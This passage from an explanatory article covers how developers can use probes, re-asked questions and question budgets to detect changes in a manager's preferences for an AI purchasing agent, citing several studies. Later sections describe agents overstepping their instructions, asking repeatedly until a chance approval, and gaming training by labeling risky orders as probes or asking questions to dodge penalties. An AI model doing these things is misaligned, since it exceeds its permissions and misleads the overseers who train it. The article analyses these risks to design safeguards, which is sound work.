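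But these were predictions of other hypothetical answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds how an agent should handle example actions, then had them supervise it through a simulated day. The way those actions were handled during the day matched the earlier answers only about 75% of the time. The simulation had no real consequences, so the mismatch could be larger when a manager is spending real money.

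Unlike a veto, a choice between two options shows which one the manager prefers. If the agent had offered both kinds of chair, the manager whose colleagues have back pain would have picked the adjustable one. The agent should include "neither" as an answer, because someone forced to choose between two bad lamps will pick one of them.

### Showing the manager what the agent held back

In the example of the hundred candidate purchases, an agent using the 25% rule holds back 20 orders each round. The manager would have approved about two of these before the office moved, and seven or eight afterwards.

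The developer could show the manager all 20 withheld orders from one round and check whether the manager would have approved at least five. The manager would approve that many in about 4% of rounds before the move and about 94% afterwards. A single session would therefore probably reveal a change that the ordinary loop could never detect. It would also avoid the disruption JetBrains caused when it switched off its filter to collect unbiased data.

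The method needs a record of what the agent held back. If the agent was trained to stay silent and left no record, the developer would have to make it draft the orders it rates worst, as ReQueST does.

### Asking an old question again

Asking about a past case again is the most direct way to check whether an old veto still holds, but people sometimes contradict themselves without having changed their minds.

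Suppose the developer picks 20 past orders that were close to the boundary and asks the manager about each again. If the manager's preferences haven't changed, suppose each answer still has a 5% chance of differing from the old one. The chance of exactly *k* changed answers is then

C(20, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 20. The table compares this with a shift in preferences that raises the chance of a changed answer to 20%.

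| Changed answers | Chance if preferences are the same | Chance after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 79.4% |

An alarm triggered by three or more changed answers would detect the shift about 79% of the time and give a false alarm in about 7.5% of runs. Lowering the threshold to two or more would detect 93% of shifts but give a false alarm in 26% of runs.

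False alarms add up if the developer repeats the check. Four checks a year would produce at least one false alarm in 27% of years, and monthly checks would do so in 61%. The developer could respond to each alarm by asking about another 20 cases, and act only if those also raise an alarm. This would cut false alarms to 0.6% of checks but catch only 63% of shifts.

The direction of the changes also matters. If the manager had originally approved ten of the orders and vetoed ten, three changes made by chance would all go the same way only about 21% of the time. So if all three changes were from veto to approval, that would be better evidence that the manager had become more permissive.

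The 5% figure is probably too optimistic for borderline cases. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used the same kind of choice between two kidney patients as Keswani and colleagues, and repeated six of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They swapped the patients' positions and reordered the details to make the repeats harder to recognise. On choices where nearly everyone agreed, people in the larger of two experiments departed from their own usual answer less than 1% of the time. On controversial choices, people did so 10% to 18% of the time across both experiments.

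If the manager's answers change 10% of the time by chance, an alarm set at three changed answers will go off in 32% of runs when there has been no real shift. To bring false alarms back to about 7% and still catch 79% of shifts to a 20% rate, the developer would need 60 cases and an alarm set at ten. Past orders that close to the boundary may be scarce, especially if the agent has kept a wide margin for years.

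Disguising the repeats is useful in an office too, because a manager who remembers the old decision may repeat it just to be consistent. The disguise can change the order of the details or the colour of the desk, but not the price, because a new price would make it a different case.

### Correcting a robot where it fails

A developer with a limited number of probes has to decide where to use them. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a robot arm. A person sets out the objects for each attempt, watches the robot, and takes over when it goes wrong. The robot then learns from the corrections.

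As the robot improves, the operator has less to correct. In the comparison campaign for one task, putting a nut on a peg, the objects started in random positions. The operator controlled the robot in about 30% of the recorded frames in the first round of corrections and 12% in the fifth.

The remaining failures were concentrated in certain starting positions. The researchers tested one trained robot on a simulated version of the nut task, with 50 attempts from each of 80 starting positions. It succeeded 86% of the time, and the hardest quarter of the positions accounted for 95% of its failures. Its training had covered the starting positions evenly, so uneven data can't explain the pattern.

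Their method, Mulligan, chooses where the next attempts should start:

1. The robot attempts the task 50 times without help, from positions spread evenly over the range.
2. The next round of supervised attempts returns to positions where the robot failed, beginning with those where it failed earliest in the task.
3. The remaining attempts fill gaps. Each starts from the position farthest from any that the researchers have already used.
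4. The operator corrects mistakes. If a correction shows only how to recover, such as picking up a dropped nut, the operator can put everything back and demonstrate the whole task.
5. The robot retrains on the new data.

The researchers tried this on three real tasks: pushing a marker into a holder, putting a nut on a peg, and fitting a cable into two clips. They compared it with the same number of supervised attempts from random positions. They evaluated the robot on 2,550 attempts from positions not in the training data, and the operators didn't know which version they were testing.

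In the final round, the full system succeeded 10 to 34 percentage points more often. But it also included a better learning method, in which a second model learns from every attempt, including failures, and chooses among the actions the robot is considering. The researchers tested the robot without this second model, so we can separate the two gains.

| Task | Random starts | Chosen starts | Chosen starts and second model | Gain from chosen starts | Gain from second model |
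|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 42% | 64% | 76% | +22 | +12 |
| Nut | 62% | 70% | 72% | +8 | +2 |
| Cable | 18% | 28% | 34% | +10 | +6 |

Choosing the starting positions accounts for roughly 60% to 80% of the total gain. Each success rate comes from only 50 attempts, and of these six gains, only the 22-point gain on the marker task was statistically significant. Combining all rounds gives stronger evidence, with chosen starts producing statistically significant average gains of 11.7, 10.9 and 6.0 points on the three tasks.

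The "chosen starts" gain also reflects some extra human work, because the full demonstrations in step 4 gave the training data 8% to 28% more human-controlled frames than the comparison campaign had. In a separate simulation test, success was 85.7% with random starts and 89.6% with evenly spread ones. Returning to past failures raised it to 92.7%, and adding full demonstrations raised it to 93.5%. Half of the gain in simulation came from spreading the attempts evenly. An office could do the same by making sure its probes cover every kind of purchase.

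The rest of the method is harder to copy. A robot's failures are easy to see, because the marker ends up on the table. When the purchasing agent fails to propose a desk, there is no visible sign. Returning to known failures would therefore mean asking again about orders the manager vetoed, and only the gap-filling step would bring up things the agent had never proposed. Probing was also low-risk for the robot, because an operator was there to rescue each attempt, and together they finished 98% of them.

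### How many probes will people tolerate?

People may stop paying attention if too many of the proposals they see are probes. In a study by Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, over 600 people looked for a film to watch on an invented streaming service that recommended five films at a time. The researchers filled between zero and five of those slots with random films.

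People reported no significant difference in how relevant, helpful or transparent the recommendations were when the list included one or two random films, but all three ratings fell when it included many. People also interacted much less with the recommendations, so the system had less to learn from. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, which describes the study, says there seems to be a fairly sharp threshold beyond which people find exploration intolerable.

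Several participants in Kim's study complained that the recommendations looked random when 40% of them were, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that random recommendations had no drawbacks. But random films are close to the worst possible probes, since a well-chosen probe has a reasonable chance of being something the person wants.

Experiments on large live systems can measure smaller effects. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a recommender that lost 0.16% of satisfied user engagement with 1% exploration slots and 0.19% with 2%. *PIE* (2023) measured the engagement lost to exploration on a video service by dividing users into four groups. One group saw exploratory videos, but its recommendations came from a model that did not learn from exploration. Its engagement fell by 0.53%, which is the loss from the probes alone. Another group saw no exploratory videos, but its recommendations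 came from a model that did learn from exploration, which isolates the value of the data.

A borderline item in a recommendation list takes people little effort because they can skip it. An approval prompt interrupts the manager with one order at a time. The purchasing agent could instead offer a list of five lamps, four that it rates as likely to be approved and one that it rates as borderline.

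A developer can set a fixed budget for questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. They counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgment of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

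Limiting the agent to between one and three questions reduced the demand on the customer's attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score. Telling the agent to ask sparingly reduced that demand by only about 16%. An agent that also checked each question against a record of the customer's earlier answers reduced it by a further 13%, with little loss in score.

These questions were about the current task, however, and Zhang and colleagues count a question as valuable only if that task needs the answer. By that standard, a question about desks in general would be a waste of time, because its benefit comes from later orders. A developer who adopts such a budget should therefore set aside part of it for probes. The amount can be approximate, since under steady drift, probing at half or twice the ideal rate adds only about a quarter to the loss.

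Repeated questions can burden people even when the agent succeeds. Saracay and colleagues describe a shopping agent that asked a simulated customer 20 questions before it looked at the catalogue, and asked more than once whether the customer wanted pockets. The customer could answer only some of them, and formed many preferences only after seeing descriptions of actual dresses.

### Approvals that nobody meant to give

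If a probe is a real order, a careless approval like those in Anthropic's planted-command test could lead to a purchase the office doesn't want. Yan's participants supervised an agent that sometimes went beyond its instructions, and those who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these oversteps. Some of these approvals were probably sincere, since 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% let it read private messages.

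Restricting probes to reversible actions would limit the damage. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners care about whether an action can be undone when they decide what to permit. Yan suggests that an agent could carry out a reversible action after a short countdown, letting the user cancel it during the countdown or undo it afterwards. Nobody has tested either idea with probes. A countdown would produce misleading data if the agent treated the manager's silence as approval, because the manager might have been away.

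Another safeguard is for the system to wait until the manager separately confirms an approval before acting on it. The closest test is discouraging. In the larger kidney experiment, a pop-up asked people to confirm each choice immediately after they made it, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On controversial choices, the same people departed from their usual answer more than 10% of the time over the two weeks. Asking again a moment later seems to get the same answer, whether or not the person thought it through. Asking the next day, or asking a different person, would probably catch more mistakes, but that is also untested.

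The agent could also ask for approval of actions it won't take, as Anthropic did with its planted commands. This works for a short experiment but not for disguised probes in an office, where a manager who approved a desk would wonder why it never arrived. Probes that won't lead to a purchase should be labelled.

### Asking until the answer is yes

An agent that keeps asking will eventually get an approval by chance. Suppose the manager doesn't want desks but mistakenly approves 5% of requests for them. An agent that asks every week and treats the first approval as a change of mind has a 93% chance of wrongly concluding within a year that the manager wants desks. If it asks four times a year, the chance is 19%. The developer should fix the number of requests in advance and count all the answers, including the vetoes before any approval.

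Repeated probes may also change what the manager wants. Saracay and colleagues think, as their paper's title says, that agents should help people construct their preferences, and a manager who comes to like desks after seeing several has not necessarily been harmed. The concern is an agent whose probes all push towards bolder and more expensive orders. The agent could reduce this risk by also probing for stricter preferences, asking whether the manager still wants things the office buys routinely.

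A developer could check whether probes had shifted a manager's boundary by showing the same orders to a second manager in a similar office who had seen no probes. If only the first manager's boundary had moved, the probes would be a likely cause. Asking the first manager whether they felt pressured might not reveal the shift. Yan's participants felt about equally in control under all three ways of setting permissions, though one group blocked 40% of the agent's oversteps and another 60%.

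### Testing a limit or overstepping it

If an agent drafts an order for a $2,000 chair, the order could be a useful probe, a mistake, or a sign that the agent tends to overspend, and it looks the same in each case. If developers excuse bad proposals that the agent has labeled as probes, training will reward it for labeling risky orders as probes. Cursor's Composer similarly learned to ask questions instead of making edits that might count against it.

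The best safeguard is for someone other than the proposer to choose the probes. A developer or a separate program could list each month's probes before the month begins. Any other bold order would then count as an ordinary proposal and be penalized as usual if vetoed. Comparing the agent's orders with the list would also show whether it was placing more bold orders of its own.

Mulligan partly supports this, because a fixed rule rather than the robot chose most of the starting positions, and the robot still learned faster. But the researchers were trying to teach the robot more efficiently and did not need to distinguish probing from overstepping. Nobody has tested whether an outside chooser would make that distinction easier.

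An outside chooser also has less information about where the agent's estimates are weak. It could use the agent's predictions, but if it picked only orders the agent is unsure about, it would miss changes, as PAHF's ask-first agent did. The list should therefore include some orders the agent is sure the manager would reject, such as desks.

The chooser also needs its own limits. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep the boundaries in place when the agent changes its plan. Under that rule, permission to ask about a $2,000 chair would not include permission to buy one.
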